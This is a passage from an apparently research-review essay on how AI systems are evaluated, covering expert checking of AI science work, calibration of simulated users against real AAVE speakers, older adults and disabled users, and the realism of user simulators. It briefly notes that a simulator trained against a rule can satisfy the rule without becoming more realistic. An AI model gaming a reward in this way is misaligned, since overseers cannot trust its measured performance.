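Agreement is less certain for failures that take more judgment to identify. Fei and colleagues do not report agreement for each type of failure, and they are less confident in the labels for shallow reasoning, the group that includes their most striking figure, the 82.5%. They also tested the judge on the same 50 runs that the experts had used to refine the categories, so it might do worse on new runs.

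*Closing the empirical loop* (2025), by Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, describes an AI system that designed three psychology studies of visual memory and imagination and analyzed data from human participants. The system calculated that the third study needed 566 participants, but the researchers had it reuse the first study's data, which came from 277. The third study found negligible relationships between memory and spatial reasoning. Anyone can notice that the sample was smaller than planned, but it takes a psychologist to judge how much that weakens the conclusion. Wehr and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that built the system, consider its rigor comparable to that of experienced researchers but concede that it is weaker at theoretical interpretation.

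### Calculations that corrected the experts

In theoretical physics, specialists have recently needed correction themselves. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts for unpublished research problems with answers that are easy to check but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a leading expert up to a day without AI. The team gave 50 of the problems to AI agents and graded the answers automatically, usually by comparing numbers. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, solved 49 at an average cost of less than $3 each.

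Astra's score seemed lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer matched the corrected one. Testers who use expert answers as their standard risk blaming the model for the experts' mistakes.

For calculations like these, a specialist no longer has to check every answer from the best models. Specialists still wrote the problems. The result also covers only one run, so the true success rate could be as low as about 89%. Weaker models made mistakes that a program could catch once it had the right number. In one problem about black holes, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas for five dimensions instead of four.

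Mathematical proofs can also be checked without an answer key. Chandra and colleagues mention two famous open problems that AI agents have solved: the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and a conjecture about percolation, the study of randomly connected networks. Both solutions come with formal proofs, written in a language a computer can check. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and results it has already checked. Nobody has to understand the argument to confirm that it is valid, so the program fully replaces the expert in finding invalid steps.

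A person still has to check that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. The percolation result concerns an infinite grid in which each link is open with a certain probability. Above a threshold probability, an infinite connected cluster appears. The theorem is that no such cluster exists exactly at the threshold. If the formal version defined the threshold incorrectly, Lean would still verify the proof, but it would be a proof of a different theorem. A mathematician therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, which is usually far less work than checking the proof.

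### Importance, framing and missing context

A correct number or a valid proof doesn't show whether the question was worth asking. Chandra and colleagues report that, in their experience, agents asked to propose new problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting. They call this a lack of "taste" and acknowledge that they cannot quantify it.

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models propose hypotheses on questions that scientists had studied in their own recent papers, and 6,749 of those scientists took part in rating them. The scientists judged how novel, feasible and likely to be true each hypothesis was, and whether they would pursue it. Three automated judges rated the same hypotheses, and their ratings did not correlate with the scientists' above 0.35 on any measure. The judges rated almost everything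 fairly good, while the scientists gave weak ideas low marks. When models had to pick the more novel of two hypotheses, they agreed with the scientist 53% to 61% of the time, little better than chance.

The judges were models from 2025, and training can close part of the gap. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings, and its predictions agreed with their preferences more than reviewers typically agree with one another. Specialists might therefore supply examples of good judgment instead of judging every idea, at least in fields where such ratings exist. But the ratings also reflect factors other than quality. Scientists were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI's ideas, even after accounting for the ratings they gave those ideas.

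A criticism can also be correct but unimportant, as the agents' self-reviews showed. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists separately assess the correctness, significance and supporting evidence of each criticism in human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. A developer who measured only correctness would not notice if a reviewer buried a fatal flaw among trivial ones.

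Framing is harder to check because a slanted review may contain no false sentence. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote two reviews from a collection of 280 papers about changing how societies produce and consume food. It selected the papers for the first review itself, and the researchers selected those for the second. The two selections overlapped by only 20%. The first review was mainstream and politically neutral, while the second was critical and paid attention to power, although nobody had asked for either slant. The researchers' selection was not neutral either, and they knew which review was which. But a reader who gets only one of these reviews cannot see how a different selection would have changed it. Lahlou and colleagues point out that people learn to spot such gaps by reading the literature, which is the work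 the assistant was supposed to save them.

Detecting unsupported generalization requires a specialist less often. When the alarm agent reviewed its own work, it recognized that six failures do not prove a method impossible, and many readers without training in the field would too. A specialist is more useful for deciding whether the gap in evidence is fatal and which experiment would fill it. The same applies to the psychology study that had half the participants it needed.

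Scientists who use an assistant for their own work can notice all these problems as they go, but few studies have followed them. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate scientists used an assistant to prepare a realistic assessment of published research. All of them said it at least doubled their speed, but none fully trusted it. They wrote most of the final report themselves, expanding on the assistant's draft and adding references. The speedup is their own estimate, and the survey percentages are consistent with a group of only 13 people. The assistant was useful to scientists who could see what its draft lacked, but this isn't evidence that it would be safe for people unable to spot those gaps.

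Some of the missing context exists only inside a project. In *Omakase* (2026), a study of an assistant that offers researchers suggestions, participants submitted current and older versions of a document from an active project. They then rated a shuffled list of questions generated from the two versions, without knowing which version each came from. A question based on the older version may be sensible and well informed, but only someone working on the project would know that the team had already settled it.

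## Small and under-represented groups of users

Failures that affect small groups of users are often harder to elicit than to recognize, unlike many failures in law and science. An assistant may fail only when a prompt is worded the way members of the group write, much as a litigant's wording can lead to a wrong answer that a lawyer's would not. A general sample includes too few of these people to reveal such a failure. A tester can instead tell a model to be 70 years old, or blind, or from Nairobi, and run it as often as they like, but this helps only if the model behaves like such people.

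### Nine groups of shoppers

Seshadri and colleagues compared a simulated customer with nine groups of real people, most with about 40 members. Six groups were American, divided by age into three groups of white speakers of Standard American English and three of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The other three groups were people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. The team could find only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 or over.

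Each participant did four of 18 tasks from τ-bench's online shop, always with GPT-4o as the assistant. The researchers chose the 18 by running each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both assistant and customer, then picking three tasks for each possible number of successes, from none to five. They removed names and personality traits from the instructions so that people would write as they normally do. For example, in a task about exchanging a keyboard and a thermostat, they changed the customer's name from Yusuf Rossi to User b63 and removed the description "detail-oriented".

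On these tasks, the assistant succeeded in 50% of the simulated conversations and 45.2% of those with Americans. The simulation therefore looks fairly accurate on average, but the average hides errors in opposite directions. Calibration error counts both:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right|$$

Here $s_i^{\text{human}}$ and $s_i^{\text{sim}}$ are the assistant's success rates with real and simulated users at difficulty level $i$, $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations, and $M$ is the number of levels (six).

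On the tasks where the assistant never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of Americans, a gap of 30.8 points. On the tasks where it succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0% of Americans, a gap of 21.0 points. These are the largest gaps among the six levels of simulated success, and their average size is 25.9 points. Because they run in opposite directions, averaging them with their signs would give only about 5 points. Over all six levels, the calibration error for Americans was 15.1.

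The gap on the hardest tasks may be partly due to how the tasks were sorted. If the assistant completes a task 30% of the time, it has about a one in six chance of failing all five runs, and the task would then count as a 0% task. The gap at the 60% level is harder to explain this way, although it is based on only three tasks.

The errors were not the same for everyone:

| Age | Standard English: success | Standard English: calibration error | AAVE: success | AAVE: calibration error |
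|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| All | 50.6% | 11.7 | 39.4% | 20.3 |

After adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, speakers of Standard American English had about 1.8 times AAVE speakers' odds of success, and about 3.5 times in the oldest group. The 33.4% comes from the 22-person group's 88 conversations, so the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The apparent decline with age among AAVE speakers is therefore uncertain, but the difference between the two dialects in the oldest group is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

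The calibration errors are also noisy. With 40 people in a group, each success rate in the formula is based on about 27 conversations, so even a perfect simulator would show an error of around 5 points. A difference of two or three points between groups therefore means little, but the difference between 11.7 and 20.3 is much harder to attribute to chance. That difference partly reflects the groups' different success rates, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results. A developer who relied on those results would get the average success rate roughly right for one group of Americans but overestimate it by more than ten points for the other.

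The cause of the difference is less clear. The two groups differed in race as well as dialect, and the study left out people who said they mix the two dialects. The two groups' messages were almost the same length (12.6 and 12.4 words) and almost equally polite, but the assistant more often took the right action with the wrong details for AAVE speakers (39.0% of tasks, compared with 25.2%). A tester who matched simulated users to each group's message length and politeness would therefore have produced two nearly identical customers and missed the problem.

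Differences between countries were smaller. Among people aged 18 to 34, the success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With groups of this size, the study could have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The participants were young and proficient in English, and the Nigerians were recruited through personal referrals, so they may not be typical of users in their countries.

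The choice of simulator mattered nearly as much as dialect. On all 115 shop tasks, the same assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, though Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks in training.

Conversations with real and simulated customers also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for difficulty. In the simulated conversations, they blamed the assistant alone for 48.9% of failures and the user alone for 40.0%. In the human ones, they blamed the assistant alone for 24.5% and the user alone for 62.2%. Real customers misunderstood the task or did only part of it. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the assistant's accuracy and might never teach it to notice a confused customer. It is debatable whether such a failure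 is the user's fault, since a good shop clerk would often have caught the misunderstanding.

### What older people ask for

Most tests of assistants use instructions that researchers wrote. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its instructions from interviews with 28 people in China, aged 59 to 84, about how they use their phones and what they would like help with. The interviews produced 249 usable instructions for assistants that operate phone apps by tapping and typing.

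About 38% of the instructions left out something the assistant needed. Another 19% described a difficulty, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it," instead of requesting an action. A further 13% referred to something on the screen with a phrase such as "this number". By comparison, the team found no indirect requests or unclear references in the instructions in MobileWorld, an existing test of phone assistants.

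The best of the nine models, Gemini-3-Flash, completed 49.8% of the tasks. To separate the effect of the wording from the difficulty of the tasks, the researchers rewrote 100 instructions as short, direct commands and ran two models again. AutoGLM's successes rose from 37 to 61, and Qwen3-VL-Flash's rose from 23 to 46.

The team also examined 63 of AutoGLM's failed runs. In 36, the main problem was that AutoGLM misunderstood the request or kept looking for an unavailable function. For example, it sometimes treated an indirect request as a general knowledge question. It lost track of a task with several steps in 21 runs, and tapped the wrong place or produced a faulty command in only two.

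The experiment shows that wording matters, but not that age is the reason. Direct commands also helped with instructions that the researchers had already classed as clear, where the two models' combined successes doubled from 8 to 16 out of 36. Nobody interviewed younger people, who might also complain that the sound is too low. The assistants had to act on a single message, so a model could not ask which number to block. The models were also weaker than the best available in late 2026. The faults were still real for the people interviewed, and a test built on tidy instructions would not have triggered most of them.

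In *Helping the Helper* (2026), Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues collected 57 questions that 27 English speakers aged 60 to 87 asked when something went wrong with a phone or tablet. The most common flaw in the questions was missing context, such as which device or app the person was using. Other questions gave so much detail that the problem was hard to find. One woman needed a phone bill from an app and explained that her son was out of town and had asked for it because his company would reimburse him.

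Some participants used their own terms, such as "tongue" for voice commands and "power going off" for a locked phone. A tester can easily instruct a simulated user to be vague or long-winded, but would be unlikely to think of these terms.

### What a model does with an identity

A tester who has no such material may tell the model which group to imitate. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this with 3,200 people in the United States and four language models, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some people answered open questions as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of the group would. The researchers then measured which set of answers the models' imitations resembled more.

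For some groups, the models sounded more like the outsiders. When asked what it is like to live in America with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. On immigration, a model playing someone with impaired vision began with a regret that few such people would think to mention, that it could not "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border".

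Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text, which rarely identifies its authors. When a text does contain the words "a blind person", a sighted writer may well have written it, so the model learns what others say about the group. The second problem was flattening, meaning the answers varied too little within a group. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, which favors typical answers over unusual ones. On five-point scales, 100 answers from GPT-4 usually covered only three points. Increasing the randomness did not fix this, because the text became gibberish before its meaning varied as much as people's answers did. A tester who simulates a hundred blind users may therefore get much the same idea of a blind user each time.

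The four models date from 2023. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Venkit, Li and colleagues audited personas generated by somewhat newer models, including GPT-4o. Penn State reports that across more than 1,500 personas, these models used stereotyped language about minority groups more often than real people with similar backgrounds did.

Models are less likely to caricature a group when the task gives them little opportunity to do so. Wang and colleagues found no such effect when the models had to judge whether a message was offensive. Seshadri and colleagues saw no obvious stereotypes when they gave the simulated shopper a name and city in India, Kenya or Nigeria, perhaps because a customer exchanging lamps has little reason to mention either.

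### Simulated disabled users

*Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied a system that lets designers chat with a simulated person with Down syndrome. The system draws on published accounts of real lives. Ten family caregivers and professionals each created three personas and questioned one.

The caregivers recognized much of the content, including the personas' mentions of visual schedules, checklists and helping with the cooking. But the delivery was wrong, in part because the personas were always cheerful. One caregiver complained that "everything has an exclamation point". The personas also gave long, polished answers that would suit a job interview, whereas some people with Down syndrome speak in one or two words at a time. The menu for creating a persona stopped at age 40, which several caregivers took as a sign of outdated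 beliefs about life expectancy.

If a tester used such a persona as a simulated user, the assistant would receive fluent paragraphs and never have to interpret a two-word message. A fact-check of the persona would not reveal this problem. The system's program for detecting stereotypes scored 99% on stereotypes about Down syndrome. But the researchers had built the program's examples from 30 sentences that GPT-4 expanded into 500 more, so the score mainly measures how well it recognizes sentences of that kind. The program also checked one sentence at a time, while the caregivers objected to a tone that ran through the whole conversation.

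The study did not include anyone with Down syndrome. Caregivers know a great deal, but they too speak for someone else, and they did not always agree on which abilities were realistic.

Other disabilities affect what a user can see or do, and describing such a disability to a model may not affect the model in the same way. *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (2025) found that models can explain color blindness but still respond as if they had normal color vision when asked to simulate it. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 under some of the constraints that blind and low-vision people work with. In their paper, *A11y-CUA Dataset*, the agent completed 78.3% of 60 everyday computer tasks under normal conditions, 41.7% with only a keyboard and 28.3% with a magnified screen.

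The researchers also recorded eight blind or low-vision people doing the tasks. Some moved through the screen item by item and others relied on shortcuts, and the agent did not reproduce these habits. If a developer used the agent to test whether a blind customer could follow an assistant's directions, the agent might fail only because it was bad at using a keyboard.

### Tools that do not speak for a group

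Beckefeld and Detjen (2026), in *NeuroDivSim*, propose a simulation tool for designers who want to consider people with conditions such as ADHD or dyslexia. The tool doesn't create a pretend person. A language model turns a description of a situation, such as booking a hotel in a noisy office, into a list of steps and ratings for things like reading demand and distraction. The designer corrects these. A fixed set of rules then calculates, without the language model, how attention, fatigue and the risk of error change from step to step under different assumptions about the user.

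In the hotel example, the estimated time is 373 seconds with the general settings, 389 with those for dyslexia and 399 with those for ADHD. Beckefeld and Detjen stress that these are not predictions, because they chose the underlying numbers by judgment. The tool lets a designer see and change the assumption that led it to flag a step, whereas a chat with a simulated person who has ADHD doesn't show where the complaints come from.

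This approach avoids inventing statements for users, but its numbers are still guesses about a group. Precise figures such as 399 seconds may also make the guesses look like measurements. In a pilot study, ten people with experience in design or software found the tool easy to understand. Only people with ADHD can show whether its warnings match the problems they have.

### The circularity problem

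All these simulators are hardest to trust where they would be most useful. Testers simulate a group because its real members are hard to find, but checking whether the simulation behaves like the group requires data from those same people.

*Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review of the research, found that authors, students or developers often stood in for the intended users, and that samples of disabled people were usually small. Even general-purpose simulators often haven't been checked against human data. *PersonaEval* (2026), for example, which simulates users of surveys, chatbots and websites, leaves this calibration to future work.

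A tester needs about 385 conversations to measure one success rate to within five percentage points. At four conversations per person, as in the shopping study, that takes nearly 100 people. Measuring the rate separately at six levels of difficulty would take almost 600, but Seshadri and colleagues found only 22 older AAVE speakers.

Synthetic data have the same problem. Sharifi and colleagues gave GPT-4o examples from their 57 questions and had it write 514 more. They avoided asking for a generic "older adult", which might have invited stereotypes. They compared the new questions with the originals and found that the two sets overlapped in meaning. Two experts on aging also judged 40 of a sample of 50 likely to have come from an older person. This is good evidence that the new questions resemble the originals, but not that 27 people represent older users in general. Of the four synthetic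 questions printed in the paper, two mention a grandchild and a third a church meeting. These details may be realistic or clichéd, and comparing the new questions with the same 57 originals can't show how common such details are among older people.

A tester could try to avoid the circularity by checking a simulator on a large group and then adapting it to a smaller one, but in the shopping study the same kind of adaptation had different effects on different groups. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer, for example, "Your name is Ramesh and you are from Mumbai, India", the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants. The equivalent change raised it by 8.6 points for Kenyans and made almost no difference for Nigerians. Asking the simulated customer to be less polite improved the match with Indian, Kenyan and AAVE-speaking participants but worsened it for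 speakers of Standard American English. Some of these shifts may be noise, since 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level after the politeness change. Still, the researchers could detect the apparent increase in error for Kenyans only because they had real Kenyans to compare against.

Some uses of a simulator don't require it to match real users. The faults that simulated users exposed in the WhatsApp health assistants needed fixing no matter who might have written the messages. The circularity is a problem when a developer wants to know how common a fault is, or concludes that the assistant is safe for the group because simulated users found no faults. Even if a small sample of real people can't show that a simulator is right, it can show that the simulator is badly wrong, as a sample of ten caregivers did by exposing the exclamation points.

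### Sparing people risk and repetition

There is still an ethical case for simulating small groups. Sharifi and colleagues argue that researchers should not extract "endless labor from vulnerable populations" to produce training data. Wang and colleagues criticize simulation but accept that it may be justified for pilot studies or when taking part would expose people to distressing material.

The smaller the group, the more testing each member has to do. Suppose a country has 200 people with a rare condition who are willing to take part in research. If ten companies each want 40 of them for every new version of an assistant, each person would have to take an average of two tests per release. Many would soon refuse, and those who stayed would become practiced testers who no longer resemble ordinary users. Simulated users reduce this burden, and they also spare people in a crisis the danger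 of trying an unfinished assistant.

The risk of overworking a small group is a good reason to remove obvious faults with simulated users before asking its members for their time, but it doesn't justify never asking them. Much of the existing research has excluded such groups rather than overworked them. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, found that most of the studies she reviewed on robots for autistic people left them out of the design stage, and nearly a fifth did not include their perspectives at any stage. Wang and colleagues compare simulated participants to an older practice in which blindfolded sighted people stood in for blind people, who move through the world differently.

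Researchers can also reduce the burden by sharing data they have already collected. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues published recordings, which others can replay, of 40.4 hours of computer use by 16 blind, low-vision and sighted participants. Developers can use these to study how a blind person handles a menu without asking anyone to do it again, but they can't learn from a recording how that person would react to an assistant built later.

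## Whether better simulators can close the gap

Recordings of real users can't react to a new assistant, but developers can use them to train a simulator that can. Most of the simulated users in the experiments so far were general-purpose assistants told to act like people, so their wordiness and constant praise may come from that choice rather than from simulation itself. Recent projects have tried to do better by training on real users' messages and modeling what the user knows.

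### Training on the user's side of the conversation

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes UserLM-8B, the simulator that came closest to real chatbot users in the realsim comparison. Developers normally train a model to write the assistant's side of a conversation, but Naous and colleagues trained theirs on 343,951 WildChat conversations to write the user's side. GPT-4o first summarized in general terms what each user wanted. UserLM-8B then learned to predict each of the user's messages, and when the user would stop writing, from that summary and the conversation so far. Training worked better from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, than from a finished assistant.

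UserLM-8B is much better at staying in the user's role. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. When GPT-4o played the user, it tried to answer its own question 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM-8B.

Naous and colleagues then tried the simulators on 65 math and Python tasks, using the same kind of gradual conversation as in the experiment with split instructions. GPT-4o, as the assistant, scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. They consider the lower figure a more realistic estimate, but no human users attempted the tasks, and UserLM-8B's own behavior may explain part of the drop. It conveyed about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o. It also added demands of its own more often (43.8% against 1.1%), such as a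 name for the function or a ban on Python's built-in min and max. Real users do both, but if a simulated user omits a requirement that the automatic check depends on, the assistant can fail without having made a mistake.

UserLM-8B scored low on the realism index from the τ-bench study, which strengthens this doubt. Zhou and colleagues found that the model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent, and that its messages contained nearly twice as many ID-like details as people's (4.8 against 2.6).

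Naous and colleagues recommend simulation for finding flaws that affect broad populations, but they think work with experts is still necessary in fields such as law, creative writing and science.

### A user who learns

*KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that tracks what its simulated user understands, so that the same answer can help one user and overwhelm another. For example, if a doctor and a patient both ask for the signs that one type of lymphoma has turned into another, a dense answer about symptoms and imaging may suit the doctor but confuse the patient.

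KnowSim starts with a map of the concepts needed to understand a good answer, which also shows which concepts depend on others. The simulated user is unaware of each concept, struggling with it, partly familiar with it or fully in command of it. After every reply, a language model records which concepts the assistant explained well and which it only mentioned. Fixed rules then update the user's knowledge:

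- A good explanation moves a concept up one step, while a mere mention only moves it from "unaware" to "struggling".
- The user can't master a concept without understanding those it depends on.
- Too much unfamiliar material at once slows all progress.

The simulated user can't bring up concepts it is unaware of, and it makes mistakes with concepts it is struggling to learn. The conversation ends when the user has learned the material, when it has made no progress for several turns, or after 15 turns.

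To check KnowSim, Lee and colleagues collected 705 conversations about competition math and questions from professional fields. Paid participants, sorted by a short test into novice, intermediate and advanced users, talked with assistants that differed in teaching style or underlying model. The team compared the assistants in pairs, using participants' ratings and, in math, how much participants had learned. When one assistant did clearly better with people, it also did better in KnowSim in 73% of the math comparisons and 74% of the others, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

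KnowSim was more accurate for novices, for whom it was right in 23 of 25 comparisons (92%), than for everyone else, for whom it was right in 30 of 47 (64%). Lee and colleagues suggest that people who already know a subject judge an assistant by more than how much it teaches them. If so, the simulator is weakest for the users who most resemble specialists.

There is also little evidence so far that modeling a changing state of knowledge improves predictions. KnowSim could be compared with simpler simulators only on overall interaction quality, because they could not produce its other ratings. KnowSim agreed with people in 77% of the 22 comparisons and a simulated user with a fixed profile in 73%, a difference of one comparison.

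KnowSim is more useful for showing why an assistant fails. When Lee and colleagues ran it with nine models, 65% of the concepts that the assistants explained to novices were too advanced or lost to overload. With advanced users, the main fault was repeating what they already knew, at 89%. A developer can act on these findings more easily than on a low rating. But KnowSim's users never forget, get bored or become frustrated, and Lee and colleagues say it should not replace studies with people.

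### When better instructions are not enough

Rewriting a simulator's instructions is cheaper than training a new model. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 τ-bench tasks by giving GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings about how people behave. Some of the simulator's habits became more like people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 percentage points.

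In *AUTOSIM*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) compared new instructions with changes to the model's weights. Their simulator plays a user who asks a search system a series of questions. By default it wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. To measure realism, they trained a classifier to tell simulated messages from real ones and reported its AUC, the chance that the classifier rates a random simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a random real one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

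A classifier separated the default simulated user's messages from real ones with an AUC of 0.88. Zerhoudi and colleagues tried a short instruction to be brief, an automated search for better instructions, and examples of real messages. The examples brought the average length down to 12.3 words, but the classifier still separated the messages from real ones as easily as before. No set of instructions brought the AUC much below 0.85.

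They then trained a small open model on real users' messages, which brought the AUC down to 0.45. In four further rounds, the model wrote several versions of each message, and the team trained it on those that the classifier rated most human. The AUC stayed between 0.42 and 0.50 during these rounds. Zerhoudi and colleagues call the system self-improving, but most of the improvement came from training on real messages.

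Three people also tried to pick out the simulated user. Each was right in 28 to 30 of 30 trials with the default version, and in 4 to 11 of 30 with the trained one. Guessing would give about 15 correct answers, so the score of 4 suggests that this person noticed a difference and took it for a sign of the human. Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, conclude that people can't tell the trained version from a real user.

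The more realistic simulated user also measured more accurately how well a search system serves people. The team ran each user's queries through the same system and scored the top five results from 0 to 1 for relevance and rank. On 116 questions from one collection, real users' queries averaged 0.016. The default user's score was too high by 0.136, and the trained user's by a statistically insignificant 0.014. Real users found nothing relevant on 86% of these questions. The default user found something on 57% of those, compared with 14% for the trained user, so testing with the default user would have missed more than half of these failures. Query length was not the main reason, because a simulated user told to be brief wrote nine-word queries and still scored 0.087 too high. On an easier collection, no simulated user's score differed detectably from real users' scores.

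AutoSim also judges whether the passages a system finds are relevant, and it did this well from the start. Zerhoudi and colleagues used its judgments to rank 12 search systems and compared the order with one based on human assessments from NIST, the US standards agency. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.66 on one year's collection and 0.91 on each of the next two, where only about three of the 66 pairs of systems were in the opposite order. The rankings still agreed when the team removed the description of the user from the judge's instructions, so judging whether a passage answers a question evidently doesn't require behaving like the person who asked it.

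A developer could therefore use an unrealistic simulated user to choose the right search system and still badly underestimate how often that system fails people. The language model's judging may not work as well in other fields, though. Language models are good at recognizing a relevant passage, but if the model doing the judging lacks the information that a court has overruled a case, a realistic simulated user can't provide it.

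*Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) also finds that training a model on real customers' messages works better than giving it instructions. Trained models with at most a billion parameters did well as simulated customers, while GPT-4o-mini, which had only instructions, scored very low on realism. The paper still advises having field experts check a simulator before anyone relies on it, because a simulated customer can sound natural and be wrong about the subject.

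### Three levels of realism

Some checks on simulators don't compare them with real users. *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for testing assistants, has a language model judge whether each simulated message fits the user's profile, goal and knowledge. The profiles come from real conversations or from experts, but the score shows only how well the simulator played its assigned user. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) describes a caller simulator graded, on some measures, by the same rules used to reward it in training. Human spot checks largely agreed with the automated grades, which shows that the judge applied the rules sensibly, but a simulator can learn to satisfy a rule without becoming more like a caller.

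In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran τ-bench with 451 people, tested ways of checking whether simulated users are realistic. They took records of people working with AI assistants on apps, games, documents and designs, and had simulated users repeat the sessions with new assistants. They assess the simulated users' realism on three levels, which one of their cases illustrates.

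The real user in this case played the shooter Rainbow Six Siege and wanted a program to draw a custom aiming mark on the screen. The user had no coding background and didn't want to edit files. When the mark failed to change color, the user complained that it was "just like not updating". GPT-5.6 Terra, playing the same user in a new session, named a programming error in a particular file and later dictated lines of code.

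An individual-level comparison checks whether the simulated user keeps the real user's goal, requirements and manner. This one did not, since the gamer could never have written those messages. A population-level comparison checks whether many simulated users have the same habits as many real ones. Across all sessions, Terra's messages contained code 3.46 times as often as real users' messages. A ranking-level comparison checks whether simulated users put assistants in the same order as real users do. Terra would give the solution to an assistant that can't find the error, so that assistant might rank as high as one that can find it unaided.

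A simulator can do well at the population level and badly at the individual level. If two simulated users swapped goals, for example, the population's habits would stay the same, but neither user would match the real person being simulated.

### Ten deliberate faults

Zhou and colleagues gave the simulated user ten faults, one at a time, and compared each faulty session with a sound one based on the same real user and assistant. A useful check should score the faulty session lower.

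| Level | What the faulty user does |
|---|---|
| Ranking | Favors one assistant; stays dissatisfied however good the work is |
| Population | Approves broken work; stops too early; states every requirement at the start |
| Individual | Pursues a different goal; forgets requirements; changes writing style; changes language; helps to fix the code |

They applied this test to the sets of measures from four earlier studies, adapted to the new sessions. The sets from SimulatorArena and from SWE-Together, a test of coding assistants, each detected six faults. VISTA's detected five, and the Sim2Real index from the τ-bench study detected none. No set detected when the user favored one assistant.

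In roughly two thirds of the pairs, the combined scores of SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together were higher for the session in which the user approved broken work. One reason is that some of these measures lower a conversation's score for complaints and corrections, so a user who accepts everything raises it.

Simulated users also make such mistakes without being told to. One was supposed to get a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. It called the results "perfect" from both an assistant that delivered image files and another that supplied only descriptions to paste into an image generator. In another session, the real user had chosen alternate history as a channel's topic. The simulated user chose internet mysteries instead, then asked for a name, logo and banner to match. This session got full marks on both VISTA's measure of goals and SWE-Together's measure of intent.

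The number of faults detected is only a rough guide to which suite is best. A fault counts as caught if any measure in a suite drops reliably, which favors suites with many measures. The Sim2Real index is a single number, and when the user's writing style changed, it fell in 91% of the repeated samples, which just missed the 97.5% required. Zhou and colleagues' suite caught all ten faults, but they had chosen the faults themselves.

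The suite also has weaknesses. At a cutoff that let through 5% of the sessions with individual-level faults, its best measure kept only 10% of the sound ones. Cutting sessions short raised some of the population-level scores, because the sound simulated users had been writing more messages than real people and shorter sessions made them look more realistic.

Having people read the conversations doesn't solve the problem either. Human raters who tried to pick the faulty session from each pair were right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the faults are hard to see without knowing what the real user wanted.

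Zhou and colleagues then scored six simulators on 351 real sessions by 348 people in 23 languages. Their overall score is the geometric mean of the scores on the three levels, so a very low score on one level is hard to offset with high scores on the others.

| Simulator | Ranking | Population | Individual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
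| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

None of the six simulated users leads on all three levels. The SimulatorArena user ranked nine assistants most accurately, with about six of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. The user built on Sonnet 5 was more realistic but got about ten pairs wrong, though with only nine assistants this difference could be chance. MIMESIS-9B, the only one of the six trained specifically to simulate users, came last overall, so training for the task does not guarantee a good simulator.

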